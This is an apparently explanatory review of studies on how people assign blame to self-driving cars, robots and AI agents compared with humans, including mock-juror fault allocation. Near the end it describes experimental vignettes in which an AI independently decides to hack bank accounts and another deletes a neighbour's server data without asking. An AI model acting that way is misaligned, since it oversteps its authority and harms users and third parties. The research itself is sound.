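When a machine seems able to plan, people excuse its accidents more readily but condemn its deliberate harm more. If this holds for AI agents, presenting one as a capable planner could help its reputation after an unlucky gamble but hurt it after a choice that looks like wrongdoing. The results combine all nine cases, however, so they don't show how much agency matters for the tsunami gamble. The models explain only about a quarter of the variation in how people judged machines, compared with half for the human, so it is only roughly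 true that people judge machines by their outcomes.

Other experiments also suggest that a machine's apparent mind affects how people judge it. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray found across nine studies that people did not want machines to make moral decisions in driving, law, medicine or war, partly because machines seem to lack a complete mind. In *Humans, machines, and double standards?*, participants judged human drivers' actions in unavoidable accidents as morally better than those of self-driving cars. Making the car seem more human narrowed the gap.

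### Braking or swerving when the odds vary

The chance of evacuating the town was always 50%, but *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) varied the odds in one of its two experiments, which had 1,638 participants in total. A self-driving car had to either make an emergency stop in its lane or swerve. It could hit someone either way, and participants learned either how likely each collision was or that the likelihood was unknown.

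People's preferences and moral judgements changed considerably with the odds when they knew them, but their answers varied less when the odds were unknown. They tended to treat staying in the lane and braking as a reasonable default, even when it did not minimise the expected harm. For example, if braking in the lane had a 60% chance of killing one pedestrian and swerving had a 40% chance of killing another, many people might still want the car to brake, even though swerving would cause fewer deaths on average.

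That preference may be sensible on real roads. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, argues that braking in a straight line is always the least risky action, because of how brakes and tyres work and how little information the car has about what it will hit. Tyres have limited grip, and a car that uses some of it to turn has less left for stopping. Participants who favoured braking may have been applying a good rule for drivers to an experiment in which the stated odds meant the rule did not hold.

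In Meder and colleagues' other experiment, the car had already hit someone. Knowing that a decision turned out badly can make the decision seem worse (an outcome effect) and the result seem more predictable than it was (a hindsight effect). Both effects were weaker when the car had stayed in its lane than when it had swerved. A manufacturer whose car swerves therefore takes an extra risk with public opinion, because people's view of the decision will depend more on whether the swerve works.

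The paper's main findings are about how people judge a self-driving car's gamble, and they don't establish a double standard for human and autonomous drivers. Mobility Lab describes the research as a comparison of the two, but the paper's abstract reports no difference between them.

### Sacrificing one person to save others

Many studies of machines' life-and-death decisions involve no gamble, because the result of each choice is certain. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) describes a runaway train in a coal mine that will kill four miners unless a repairman or a repair robot switches it onto a side rail, where it will kill one. This is a version of the trolley problem, a standard thought experiment in moral philosophy.

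Participants thought it was more permissible for the robot than for the repairman to sacrifice the one miner. They blamed the repairman much more for switching the train than for leaving it alone, but blamed the robot almost equally for either.

*Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) tested closely matched versions in Japan and the United States and found that people in both countries blamed a robot more than a human for failing to intervene. An earlier Japanese study by Komatsu had not found this pattern, but it differed from the original in several ways.

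Two other attempts gave different results. Hidalgo and colleagues repeated the coal mine experiment with 711 Americans and found no sign that people judged a robot especially harshly for doing nothing. Overall, participants blamed the human more than the robot (45 versus 37 on a 100-point scale) and blamed action more than inaction. Each participant judged both the robot and the human, which may have made their answers more consistent.

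*Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* reports three experiments with Chinese students (described in Hedrih, 2023, *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents*). In one, 195 students read a trolley case and judged either an AI or a human. Whether or not the agent diverted the trolley, students rated the AI's decision as less moral than the human's and blamed the AI more, but they did not rate its decision as more wrong or less permissible. In another experiment, with 236 other students, they did not rate the AI's decisions as less moral, but they still blamed the AI more in the trolley case.

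Participants in these studies responded differently when saving the group required pushing someone off a footbridge. In *Machines and humans in sacrificial moral dilemmas* (2023), people expected humans and robots to make the same choice in the trolley case, but in the footbridge case, more people thought a robot should push than thought a human should. The Chinese students judged pushing someone as worse than doing nothing, and it made no difference whether a human or an AI did it.

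People don't always prefer a robot to save the greatest number. Across eight experiments with 3,752 participants in *Innocence over utilitarianism*, people thought better of a robot that rescued one innocent accident victim than of one that rescued two people who had caused the accident. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* reports that people judged a human lifeguard no more harshly for one choice than for the other.

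These mixed results don't clearly show that people want machines to be more calculating than humans. Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, conclude that people expect the same decisions from both but judge those decisions differently afterwards. They think people can imagine how hard it would be for a repairman to send a train towards someone, and accept this as a justification for not doing it. Because people cannot imagine the robot's experience, they see no obvious excuse for its inaction. Malle and Scheutz suggest that machines will have to explain their reasons.

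The coal mine case gives little direct evidence about risk appetite. Someone can oppose switching the train because it is wrong to kill one miner to save four, without being cautious about risk. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) recounts an objection by the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids that a real car can only estimate the results of its options. The paper does not consider this a fundamental difference from trolley cases. It may matter a good deal for public opinion, since Meder and colleagues' participants changed their judgements when the odds changed.

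The coal mine studies suggest that caution won't always protect a machine's reputation. An algorithm that chose the safe option in the tsunami case fared as well as a politician, but that option saved half of the town. In some of the coal mine experiments, people blamed a robot more than a human for leaving the train alone, which lets four people die.

### Bold and cautious robots

A robot's gambles can affect the people who work with it. Bridgwater, Giuliani and colleagues (2020), in *Examining profiles for robotic risk assessment*, asked 40 people to supervise a robot at a simulated nuclear site. The participants watched it make risky decisions, could question it, and then accepted or changed each decision. Performance affected their pay.

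The robot took one of four approaches to risk. Three of them fit the model V − bR, where V is the expected return, R is the risk, and b is the weight on risk. A risk-averse robot has a positive b, a risk-neutral robot has a b of zero, and a risk-seeking robot has a negative b, which means it takes extra risk even when this somewhat lowers the expected return. The fourth approach imitated how people deal with risk.

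Participants trusted the risk-seeking robot significantly less than the risk-averse, the risk-neutral or the human-like robot. Trust did not differ significantly among those three, and the researchers concluded that engineers could choose any of them without much effect on trust. With only 40 participants, though, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

Distrust of the risk-seeking robot may simply be good judgement, because a robot that accepts a lower expected return in order to take more risk will usually cost its supervisor money. The experiment included no human partner who took the same risks, so it cannot show whether people would have been more forgiving of a human. It suggests that the preference for high-variance forecasters that Dietvorst found may not extend to a robot that gambles with people's pay.

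A robot can also hinder its partner by misjudging their attitude to risk. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020), people and a robot stacked cups together and could build either a stable tower or an unstable one with a better expected result. One version of the robot assumed that its partner would usually choose the better expected result, so it reached for the wrong cup and got in the way. Another version allowed for people's caution, correctly predicted that they would choose the stable tower, and helped to build it.

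Participants finished faster with the robot that allowed for caution, and got in each other's way less. They also rated it as a more efficient teammate, though most other ratings did not differ significantly. The study had only ten participants and did not vary how much risk the robot itself took. Still, an agent that acts for someone needs information about how much risk that person would take, even if it estimates the odds perfectly.

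### Robots that encourage people to gamble

A robot can influence how much risk people take without making any decision itself. *The Robot Made Me Do It* (Heath, 2021) summarises an experiment by Yaniv Hanoch and colleagues with 180 psychology students, most of them women. The students played a computer game in which they earned money each time they pumped a balloon, but lost that balloon's earnings if it burst. One group played alone, another beside a silent humanoid robot, and a third beside a robot that encouraged them to take risks.

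Students with the encouraging robot pumped significantly more often and burst more balloons. Unlike the others, they did not change their behaviour after a balloon burst. The silent robot made no difference, so the encouragement mattered more than the robot's presence.

The encouraged students also earned significantly more money. People often stop pumping too early in this game to maximize their earnings. In a simple version of the game, a balloon is equally likely to burst on any of 128 pumps, and each pump earns one cent. Someone who plans to stop after n pumps will earn n × (1 − n/128) cents on average. Stopping at 30 earns about 23 cents, stopping at 64 earns the maximum of 32, and stopping at 98 earns about 23.

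The robot's encouragement may therefore have corrected the students' excessive caution, but it would hurt someone who was already pumping too much. The summary also mentions no group that got the same encouragement from a person, so the experiment cannot show that people follow a robot more readily than a human.

*Tactile interaction with a robot leads to increased risk-taking* (2022) used the same game and found that people took more risk when they touched a robot. People with more negative attitudes to robots took less risk when one was present, but their attitudes made no significant difference when they played without one. This suggests that people who dislike robots may resist their influence, though it is only a correlation.

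It is less clear whether trusting a robot leads people to take more risks. *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) describes the question as unexplored. It distinguishes perceived trust, which is associated with seeing less risk, from behavioural trust, which is reflected in the risks people take.

### Changing the size of the gamble

Few of these experiments varied the gamble itself. Meder and colleagues varied the odds of a collision, but most of the others varied who or what made the decision, how the machine seemed, or the outcome. Bridgwater and colleagues varied the robot's approach to risk but didn't compare it with a person's.

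Hidalgo and colleagues varied the number of lives at stake, though not to test its effect. The tsunami threatened 10,000 people, the forest fire two towns of about 100,000 each, and the hurricane two cities of 500,000 each. The results were similar across this hundredfold range. But the odds were always 50%, and the gamble and the safe option always saved the same number of people on average, so the experiments cannot show whether people would let an algorithm gamble if the odds were good enough.

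Researchers could find out by telling separate groups that the evacuation has a 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% chance of success, and asking whether the politician or the algorithm should attempt it. Suppose half of participants would approve of the politician's gamble at 60%, but of the algorithm's only at 80%. To win that approval, the politician's gamble would have to save an average of 1,000 more people than the safe option, and the algorithm's 3,000 more. Asking participants before they know the result would also distinguish a preference for cautious machines from anger at a machine that has failed.

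## Who is blamed when a machine causes the same harm as a person?

When a machine causes an accident on its own, people often blame it slightly more than they would blame a person. When a person and a machine share control and both make a mistake, people tend to blame the person more. They may also blame the company behind the machine, and sometimes the victim.

### The path model of blame

The path model of blame, which Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) set out in *A Theory of Blame*, describes the questions people consider when they decide how much someone is at fault. For a car that hits a pedestrian, the questions would be:

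1. Did the driver cause the injury? If not, people have no reason to blame the driver.
2. Did the driver intend it?
3. If so, what were the driver's reasons? In an early version of the model, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) proposed that blame is lowest when the reasons justify the action and highest when they don't.
4. If not, should the driver have prevented the injury, and could the driver have done so? People blame the driver more if both answers are yes.

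Nobody can deliberately prevent something they have no way to foresee, so foresight matters to the last question.

Most crash experiments describe accidents, so reasons for acting matter little to blame. Under the model, people may blame a self-driving car more than a human driver for the same accident because they think the car did more to cause it, had a stronger duty to prevent it, or was better able to prevent it. Holding the car to a stronger duty just because it is a machine is a double standard, but blaming it more because it could have braked sooner is not, provided it really could have.

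### When a machine or a person acts alone

In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023) asked 206 British people to imagine being a passenger in six traffic incidents. Half read that the driver was an experienced human, and half read that it was an autonomous system. Both drivers had an "impeccable safety record".

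The six incidents were a child running out from between parked cars, a pedestrian crossing the road, passengers crossing in front of a stopped bus, a deer jumping into the road, a second car pulling out of a junction, and a tree falling. Each had three versions, ending in a near miss, a collision without injuries, or a collision with injuries.

Participants blamed the autonomous system more than the human in five of the six incidents. The difference was small, with the type of driver explaining about 4% of the variation between participants. It appeared only when there was a collision, which fits the idea that people judge machines largely by outcomes.

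Participants in *The Blame Game*, by Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues, blamed the human more than the machine in the bus incident. Averaged over all six incidents, the difference in blame between human and machine was not statistically significant.

The researchers suspected that the bus made the difference. A stopped bus is a clue that passengers may be about to cross, and people may expect a human to work this out but not a machine. A deer gives no such warning, so avoiding it depends on fast reactions, which people expect of machines.

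They tested this with another 200 people by changing how much warning the driver had. In one incident, a pedestrian at the edge of the pavement either faced the road and looked both ways or faced away from it before stepping out. In another, pedestrians emerged from in front of a bus or a lorry. Participants blamed the human more when there was a clear warning and the autonomous system more when there was not.

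This supports the third explanation, that people blame whichever driver they think was better able to prevent the accident. The evidence is not strong, because the effect was small and barely statistically significant. But a general prejudice against machines would not easily explain why the pattern reversed.

Trust followed a different pattern from blame. Even in the bus incident, participants did not trust the autonomous system more than the human afterwards. Participants who had trusted self-driving cars more beforehand tended to trust a particular self-driving car more after an incident (a correlation of about 0.6), but their earlier trust did not predict how much they blamed it. A manufacturer could therefore lose customers after a crash even if people did not blame it.

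Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found less evidence that people adjust blame for what machines are good at. They compared mistakes in simple, complex and novel situations. In one simple situation, a driver enters an empty roundabout and crashes into the middle of it. Novel situations are rare for a driver and require some improvisation, which tends to be hard for machines.

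In the larger of two experiments, 317 people each read five crash stories. On a 100-point scale, average blame was about 73 in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones. People blamed both human and machine drivers less in difficult situations. But they blamed machines more than humans overall, and made no extra allowance for machines in novel situations.

Participants also thought a mistake was more likely when a machine was driving. They should have thought the opposite if they blamed machines because they expected them to drive better. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people may hold machines to a higher standard of duty even while thinking them less competent. However, participants gave their expectations after reading about five crashes, which may have influenced their answers.

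The overall difference in blame also came mainly from two of the five stories. In the other three, the difference was too small to rule out chance. Zhang and colleagues argue that "difficulty" is too crude a category, because a situation can be hard in ways that favour either a human or a machine. The two papers are easier to reconcile if the details of each accident matter more than its general difficulty.

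### What happens when people learn the details

The largest of these experiments also suggests that blame depends on the details. In *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024) asked 2,647 people to investigate a crash at a busy junction. Either a human taxi driver or a self-driving car had hit another car and injured its driver. The first description did not make clear what had gone wrong.

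Before reading five more pieces of evidence, participants blamed the self-driving car slightly more than the taxi driver, at 64.0 against 59.8 on a 100-point scale. The new evidence, based on the path model, covered whether the driver or car had wanted the crash, had caused it intentionally, could have foreseen it, was a capable driver, and had tried to prevent it. After participants had read all five pieces, average blame rose to 72.9, and the difference between human and machine was no longer statistically significant.

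One interpretation is that people fill gaps in a story with assumptions unfavourable to machines, and drop them when they have better information. If so, the first news reports of a driverless crash, before anyone knows the cause, may harm a company more than the investigation.

But the averages may be equal only because two opposite differences cancel out. The researchers told half of the participants that the crash was intentional, which raised blame by about 12 points for the human and 6 for the car. If average blame was the same for both, participants must have blamed the human about three points more for deliberate crashes and the car about three points more for accidents. The gap for accidents is nearly as large as the original four-point gap. Stojilović and colleagues consider these differences negligible, and they are small.

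Whether the driver had tried to prevent the crash mattered more. In all 14 versions that drew the most blame, the driver or car had not tried to prevent the crash. Participants blamed poor drivers more than capable ones, although the path model predicts that people will excuse those who could not have done better. The researchers had described general driving skill rather than the ability to avoid this crash, and participants may have thought that a bad driver should not have been on the road. A company that excuses its machine's mistake by citing the machine's limitations could face the same response.

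### Blame for the people behind the machine

Participants in the same experiment also rated how much they blamed other people and companies. They rated each party separately, so they could blame one more without blaming another less.

| Who participants blamed | When a self-driving car crashed | When a human taxi driver crashed |
|---|---|---|
| The taxi company | 68.4 | 34.8 |
| The car's programmer | 70.9 | Not asked |
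| The car's manufacturer | 65.7 | Not asked |
| The driver's instructor | Not asked | 21.1 |
| The injured driver of the other car | 26.3 | 20.9 |

The taxi company received almost twice as much blame when its car drove itself, a difference of 34 points. This is far larger than any difference in blame between the car and the human driver. Experiments that measure only the driver's blame therefore miss most of the extra blame after a machine's accident.

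Participants blamed the injured driver slightly more when the other car was self-driving. Stojilović and colleagues suggest that people look for someone other than the machine to blame, and perhaps assume that a self-driving car would not have made the mistake.

It is also unclear what people mean when they blame a car. They may think the car itself is at fault, or they may be using "the car" as shorthand for its maker. They could mean only that the car caused the harm, as when someone blames a forest fire for driving people from their homes.

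In *Hazardous machinery*, Rael Dawtry and Mitchell Callan found that people blamed a machine more for the same harm when they thought of it as an autonomous robot rather than an ordinary machine. A company that advertises its product as autonomous may therefore lead people to blame the product more when it causes harm.

People can also be more lenient when a machine causes harm. *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) found that people were less outraged by sex discrimination in hiring when an algorithm was responsible than when a person was, mainly because they were less likely to think the algorithm was prejudiced. They were also less inclined to hold the company responsible, whereas people blamed the taxi company more when its car drove itself.

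The path model helps explain the contrast. Discrimination by a person suggests a bad motive, and people condemn the motive as well as the action. An algorithm seems to have no motive, so they have less to condemn. In a traffic accident, people don't usually think the human driver had a bad motive either, so they ask who should have prevented it. If the car was self-driving, the company that owns it is an obvious candidate. A company should be just as obvious a candidate when its hiring algorithm rejects women, but people seem less likely to blame it in that case.

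### When a person and a machine share control

In shared control, a person and a machine can both act, or one supervises the other. In many new cars, the automation steers and brakes while a person watches the road. In other designs, the person drives and the automation intervenes to prevent a crash.

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested both arrangements in five studies with almost 5,000 people, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*. In every story, a car killed one or more pedestrians. In some, the main driver was on a safe course until the second driver wrongly swerved, so only the second driver made a mistake. In others, the main driver headed for a pedestrian and the second driver failed to intervene, so both made a mistake.

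The table shows results from the first study. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, reports them in more detail. The ratings run from 0 to 100 and combine blame with causal responsibility.

| Main driver and second driver | Only the second driver makes a mistake | Both make a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Human, then machine | Human 19, machine 84 | Human 78, machine 53 |
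| Machine, then human | Machine 16, human 87 | Machine 57, human 73 |
| Machine, then machine | 22 and 81 | 68 and 69 |
| Human, then human | 21 and 84 | 74 and 74 |

When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver heavily, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the human more. They also blamed a machine 11 to 15 points less for the same action when its partner was a human rather than another machine.

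The human's duty to supervise cannot fully explain why participants blamed the human more than the machine. When the human supervised, participants might reasonably have thought that catching the machine's mistakes was the human's job. But they also blamed the human more when the machine was the supervisor and failed to catch the human's mistakes. Awad and colleagues leave the reason open, but one possibility they raise is that people prefer to explain events by what someone chose to do, and are unsure whether a machine chooses anything.

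Awad and colleagues see a similar reaction to a real crash in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, hit a lorry and killed the Tesla's driver. According to Tesla, neither the driver nor Autopilot detected the lorry's white side against a bright sky. Rumours soon spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, but investigators found no evidence for them.

The researchers worry that juries will be too lenient with manufacturers when both driver and car make mistakes, and that companies will then have too little reason to improve their cars. They suggest that governments may need to set safety standards instead of leaving the matter to the courts.

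Their own results make this less certain. The human received about 17 points more blame than the machine in each of the first two studies, but only 11 more in a study that presented the crash as a newspaper article. Among a representative sample of 2,000 Americans who read similar articles, the difference was less than 3 points. Most jurors probably resemble this last group more than the online volunteers in the earlier studies. People fairly consistently blame the human more, but the difference may be small among the general public.

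### Why another study found the opposite

Du and Peng Liu, who led the Asian surveys on acceptable risk, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They also asked about cars in which a human supervises the automation. The Society for Risk Analysis' *People blame a vehicle's automated system more than its driver* reports that participants assigned more blame and responsibility to the automation and its manufacturer for a crash the automation caused than to the human for a crash the human caused. They also judged the automation's crash more severe and less acceptable, and thought its victim deserved more compensation.

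Liu and Du call this pattern "blame attribution asymmetry". They think crashes caused by automation arouse stronger negative feelings, which increase blame. If so, familiarity with automated cars might reduce the blame. In an earlier field experiment, Liu and colleagues had 300 people ride in a partly automated car, and afterwards the passengers trusted such cars more and felt less negative about them.

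The two sets of results mostly answer different questions.

| What went wrong | What the researchers compared | Who received more blame |
|---|---|---|
| Both failed to avoid the pedestrian (Awad and colleagues) | The human and the machine in the same crash | The human |
| One of them wrongly swerved (Awad and colleagues) | Whichever one swerved | About equal |
| One of them caused the crash (Liu and Du) | A crash caused by the machine and another caused by the human | The machine |

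Liu and Du's result does not contradict Awad and colleagues' main finding, because Liu and Du did not ask participants to divide blame between two drivers who had both failed. The two studies still disagree, to a lesser extent, about crashes that only one driver causes, where Awad and colleagues found little difference in blame between human and machine.

Wording may explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues point out that Liu and Du attributed the machine's crash to a "malfunction" and the human's to "inattentiveness". A malfunction suggests a defective product, while most drivers have been inattentive at some time. Awad and colleagues' stories are the fairer test of a double standard because the human and the machine made the same wrong turn. However, real investigators tend to describe human and machine failures differently.

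### Blaming a driver who could hardly have helped

A person who supervises a machine may have little chance of correcting its mistake. People find it hard to stay alert when they have nothing to do, and a driver who has stopped paying attention needs time to understand what is happening before taking over.

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested whether the public allows for this. They analysed answers from 238 licensed drivers, who read about a car that had driven itself without trouble for a long time. The car then encountered a situation it couldn't handle and signalled the human to take over immediately. The human failed to, and the car crashed.

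The driver was either fully attentive or distracted. Some distracted drivers had chosen to read the news or look for a podcast, while others' minds had wandered to dinner or holiday plans. Participants recognised that distracted drivers were less aware of the road and less able to avoid the crash, but still held the driver mainly responsible, by an estimated 65 points more than the car and 56 more than the manufacturer on a 100-point scale. Thinking that the driver was less able to take over did not lead them to shift responsibility to the manufacturer, even when the driver's mind had wandered unintentionally.

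This seems to conflict with the path model, in which people excuse someone who could not have prevented the harm. Many participants said that the driver had chosen to use the car and had accepted the duty to supervise it, which partly resolves the conflict. On this view, the driver was at fault before the emergency, for letting their attention slip.

Blaming a driver for inattention is reasonable if they chose to read the news, but less reasonable if their mind wandered after a long, uneventful drive, since few people could avoid this. Beckers and colleagues argue that a driver's responsibility should not exceed their ability to control the car, and that the manufacturer should carry more of it. But their experiment may overstate how harshly people judge the driver, because they asked participants who was "responsible", which can mean having a duty as well as being at fault.

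The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a driver's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over what it did, and so protect the system and its makers.

The best-known candidate for blame is Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Arizona in 2018. The car's software recognised only in the last few seconds that it should brake, but did not brake. Vasquez was distracted and braked too late.

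A county prosecutor cleared Uber of criminal liability. Arizona prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

The National Transportation Safety Board spread the blame more widely, dividing it among Uber, its car, the safety driver, the victim and the state of Arizona, according to Columbia Engineering. Marc Green says the board's report named the driver, Vasquez, as the probable cause and treated the others as merely contributing. He finds this inexplicable, because the board had recognised that the car had completed the same test route 72 times without incident, which was bound to make the driver less vigilant.

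Vasquez is an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone, because watching the road was a safety driver's whole job and an attentive one might have saved Herzberg's life. But Uber designed the job and chose to rely on one person's attention during hours of uneventful driving. Both can be at fault, though only Vasquez was criminally prosecuted.

The public seems to take a similar view. *When both human and machine drivers make mistakes* (Zhai, Gao and colleagues, 2023) reports an analysis of public comments on the Uber case and an experiment based on it. People held both the test driver and the manufacturer responsible, the driver more so, and gave conflicting reasons for their judgements.

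People hold the human less responsible when a car is more automated. Zhai, Wang and Liu (2023), in *Human and machine drivers*, found that this is partly because people think the human has less control. Participants in Beckers and colleagues' experiment may have been so strict because the driver still had a steering wheel and could, in principle, have used it.

### Blame and credit in teams with robots

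In *Who Should I Blame?* (2006), Taemie Kim and Pamela Hinds found that when a robot had more autonomy, people working alongside it gave it more credit and more blame, and gave less of both to themselves and their co-workers. When the robot explained its behaviour, people blamed their co-workers less but did not blame the robot less.

In *Attributing Blame to Robots*, Furlough, Stokes and Gillan asked people to divide blame for a team's failure among a human, a robot and the circumstances. People generally blamed the human most. They blamed the robot almost as much as the human if it was autonomous, but only slightly more than the circumstances if it was not.

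The World Economic Forum's *We blame robots for work accidents when they're autonomous* (2019) suggests that employers may prefer robots that people see only as tools. Employees who work with such a robot may then get most of the blame when it fails. Giving the robot more autonomy could reduce the blame they get, but also the credit they get when things go well.

Studies differ on whether people credit machines as readily as they blame them. *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human’s trustworthiness* cites earlier studies in which people blamed automation for bad results but were reluctant to credit it for good ones. Drewlo's *Who’s to Blame?* describes experiments by Louis Longin and colleagues in which participants gave AI assistants that played an active part more credit than blame. Participants held even basic assistants partly responsible alongside their human users,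 although they strongly regarded all the assistants as tools.

None of these teams included an AI agent of the kind that companies now use in offices. Such an agent might order far too much stock, and the employee who approves its orders might fail to notice. If people react as they did to the crashes in Awad and colleagues' study, they will blame the employee more than the agent. The employee is in an even worse position if the agent places hundreds of sensible orders a day, because checking them all carefully may be as unrealistic as watching an empty road for hours. If the agent orders without approval, people will probably put more of the blame on the agent and the company that chose to use it.

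## Who answers for harm done by an AI agent that cannot be sued?

An AI agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it or make it pay. Even if people think the agent is partly at fault, the cost of the harm has to fall on the company that offers it, the person who used it, or the victim. In a recent experiment, about a third of mock jurors assigned some of the fault to the AI itself. When they had to reassign that share, they often did not assign all of it to the company.

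### How blame moves as the AI becomes more autonomous

Participants in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* read about an AI that hacked hundreds of bank accounts, costing the bank and its clients millions of dollars. In one version, a user told the AI to make money quickly by breaking into the accounts. In another, the user told it only to "generate money quickly", and the AI decided to hack the bank. In the last, he mentioned that he wanted money for a political campaign but gave no instruction, and the AI decided for itself to seek money and influence.

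Just over 50 people read each version. They rated the user and the AI separately, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Who decided | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the illegal method | 87 | 47 |
| The user chose the goal and the AI chose the method | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both | 49 | 73 |

Participants blamed the AI more when it chose the illegal method, but their blame did not increase further when it also chose the goal. The drop in the user's blame is easy to explain, since he ordered a crime in the first version and made a vague but legal request in the second. The rise in the AI's blame is better evidence that autonomy matters, because the AI hacked the same bank both times.

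More surprisingly, the user still got a blame rating of 49 when he had only talked about his plans. If people react similarly at work, an employee who gives an agent a vague instruction could get a fair amount of blame for whatever the agent does on its own.

### When the human and the AI swap roles

The researchers then had another 160 people read versions in which the AI gave the instruction and a human hacked the bank. The table compares how much blame the AI and the human received in the same role.

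| Part played | Blame if human | Blame if AI |
|---|---|---|
| Told the other to hack the bank | 87 | 57 |
| Hacked the bank as instructed | 87 | 47 |
| Told the other only to make money | 50 | 26 |
| Chose to hack the bank, and did it | 94 | 74 |

People blamed the human 20 to 40 points more each time. But in crashes where a person or a machine acts alone, people often blame the machine slightly more. The kind of harm may explain the difference. Hacking a bank is deliberate, and Hidalgo's participants also judged humans more harshly than machines for deliberate wrongs.

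The researchers suggest that people see an AI as less free than a human to refuse an instruction. This fits the finding that the widest gap, 40 points, is between a human and an AI that both did as they were told. However, that comparison combines two separate experiments, and the participants in the second were about seven years older on average. It is also much stranger for a person to rob a bank because an AI suggested it than for an AI to follow orders.

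Another experiment added the company that developed the AI to the scenario. In one version, the company found in testing that the AI could attack banks but released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, it never ran the tests. Participants saw the company as a major cause of the harm and blamed it about equally in both versions. Mentioning the company lowered their ratings of the user but hardly changed their ratings of the AI.

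Participants also blamed the user less when the researchers described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When he had asked only for money, they rated his blame at 28, compared with 50 when the AI was a single system. They were not dividing a fixed amount of blame, so they did not have to lower his rating. A lawyer defending the user of an AI agent might therefore help their client by describing the agent's developer and components in detail.

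### Four cases for mock jurors

Jurors in many American civil cases must assign percentages of fault that add up to 100. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to do this for two of four invented cases. In each case, the victim had lost $100,000 and sued both the user of an AI system and the company that had developed and deployed it.

- **Fake kidnapping:** A fan cloned an influencer's voice, using an AI system and other software, and shared recordings in which she seemed to say she had been kidnapped. A scammer used one to trick her husband into paying a ransom.
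- **Weight-loss plan:** A man with a kidney condition followed an AI's diet plan, which a friend had passed on to him, and ignored its warning to see a doctor first. He also followed the friend's own advice to fast, which damaged his kidneys.
- **Leaked manuscript:** An author sent an unpublished novel to a friend, who uploaded it to an AI system to get feedback. The company trained the AI on the text, other users extracted parts of it, and the author lost a book deal.
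- **Data loss:** A restaurant owner asked an AI to fix a slow website, without mentioning that a neighbour's electronics shop kept its data on the same server. The AI found the server full, assumed that old orders no longer mattered, and deleted them without asking. Most belonged to the shop, whose owner had ignored two emails recommending backups.

The participants first learned a simplified legal definition of fault. A party is at fault if it acted without reasonable care, the harm would probably not have happened otherwise, and such harm was foreseeable. They then judged their two cases in three phases:

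1. They divided the fault among the victim, the company, the user and the AI.
2. They learned that the AI could not bear legal fault, and divided the fault among the other three.
3. They learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and divided the fault again.

In the first phase, 36% of participants put some fault on the AI in at least one of their cases. They did so in 40% of judgements about the manuscript and 37% of those about the lost data. The rates were lower for the kidnapping (16%) and the diet (10%), where the researchers wrote the case so that the company did not contribute to the harm. One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault for the lost data because the AI had not checked with anyone before deleting it.

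People who saw more of a mind in the AI systems they used every day put little or no more fault on the AI than people who saw less of one. They may have applied the definition of fault to whatever did the damage, without thinking of the AI as a person.

### Where the AI's share of the fault went

Three participants gave identical answers about the manuscript in the first phase, but different answers once they could no longer blame the AI.

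| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror B, without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror C, without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A gave the AI's whole share to the company. Juror B divided it among the other three parties in proportion to their existing shares, multiplying each by 100/85. Juror C increased the victim's and the user's shares and reduced the company's.

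Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the AI's fault ends up with the victim or the user, and they measure it in two ways. Absolute leakage compares each answer with Juror A's, which assigns all of the AI's fault to the company. By this measure, Juror B shifts 8 percentage points of fault (2 to the victim and 6 to the user) and Juror C shifts 25. Proportional leakage compares each answer with Juror B's, so Juror B shifts nothing and Juror C shifts about 17 points (13 to the victim and 4 to the user).

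With a small allowance for rounding, the researchers found absolute leakage in 71 of the 97 judgements (73%) that had put fault on the AI. They found proportional leakage in 26 of 95 (27%), leaving out two judgements that had given the AI all the fault and so had no other shares to scale up.

The figures differ so much because many participants answered roughly as Juror B did, scaling up everyone's share. In this example, that gives the company only 40 of every 85 points of the AI's fault, so more than half counts as absolute leakage, even though the participant's view of how the other three compare hasn't changed. The 73% is the relevant figure for those who believe a company should answer for everything its AI does. The 27% is a better measure of how often people became harder on the victim or the user relative to the company.

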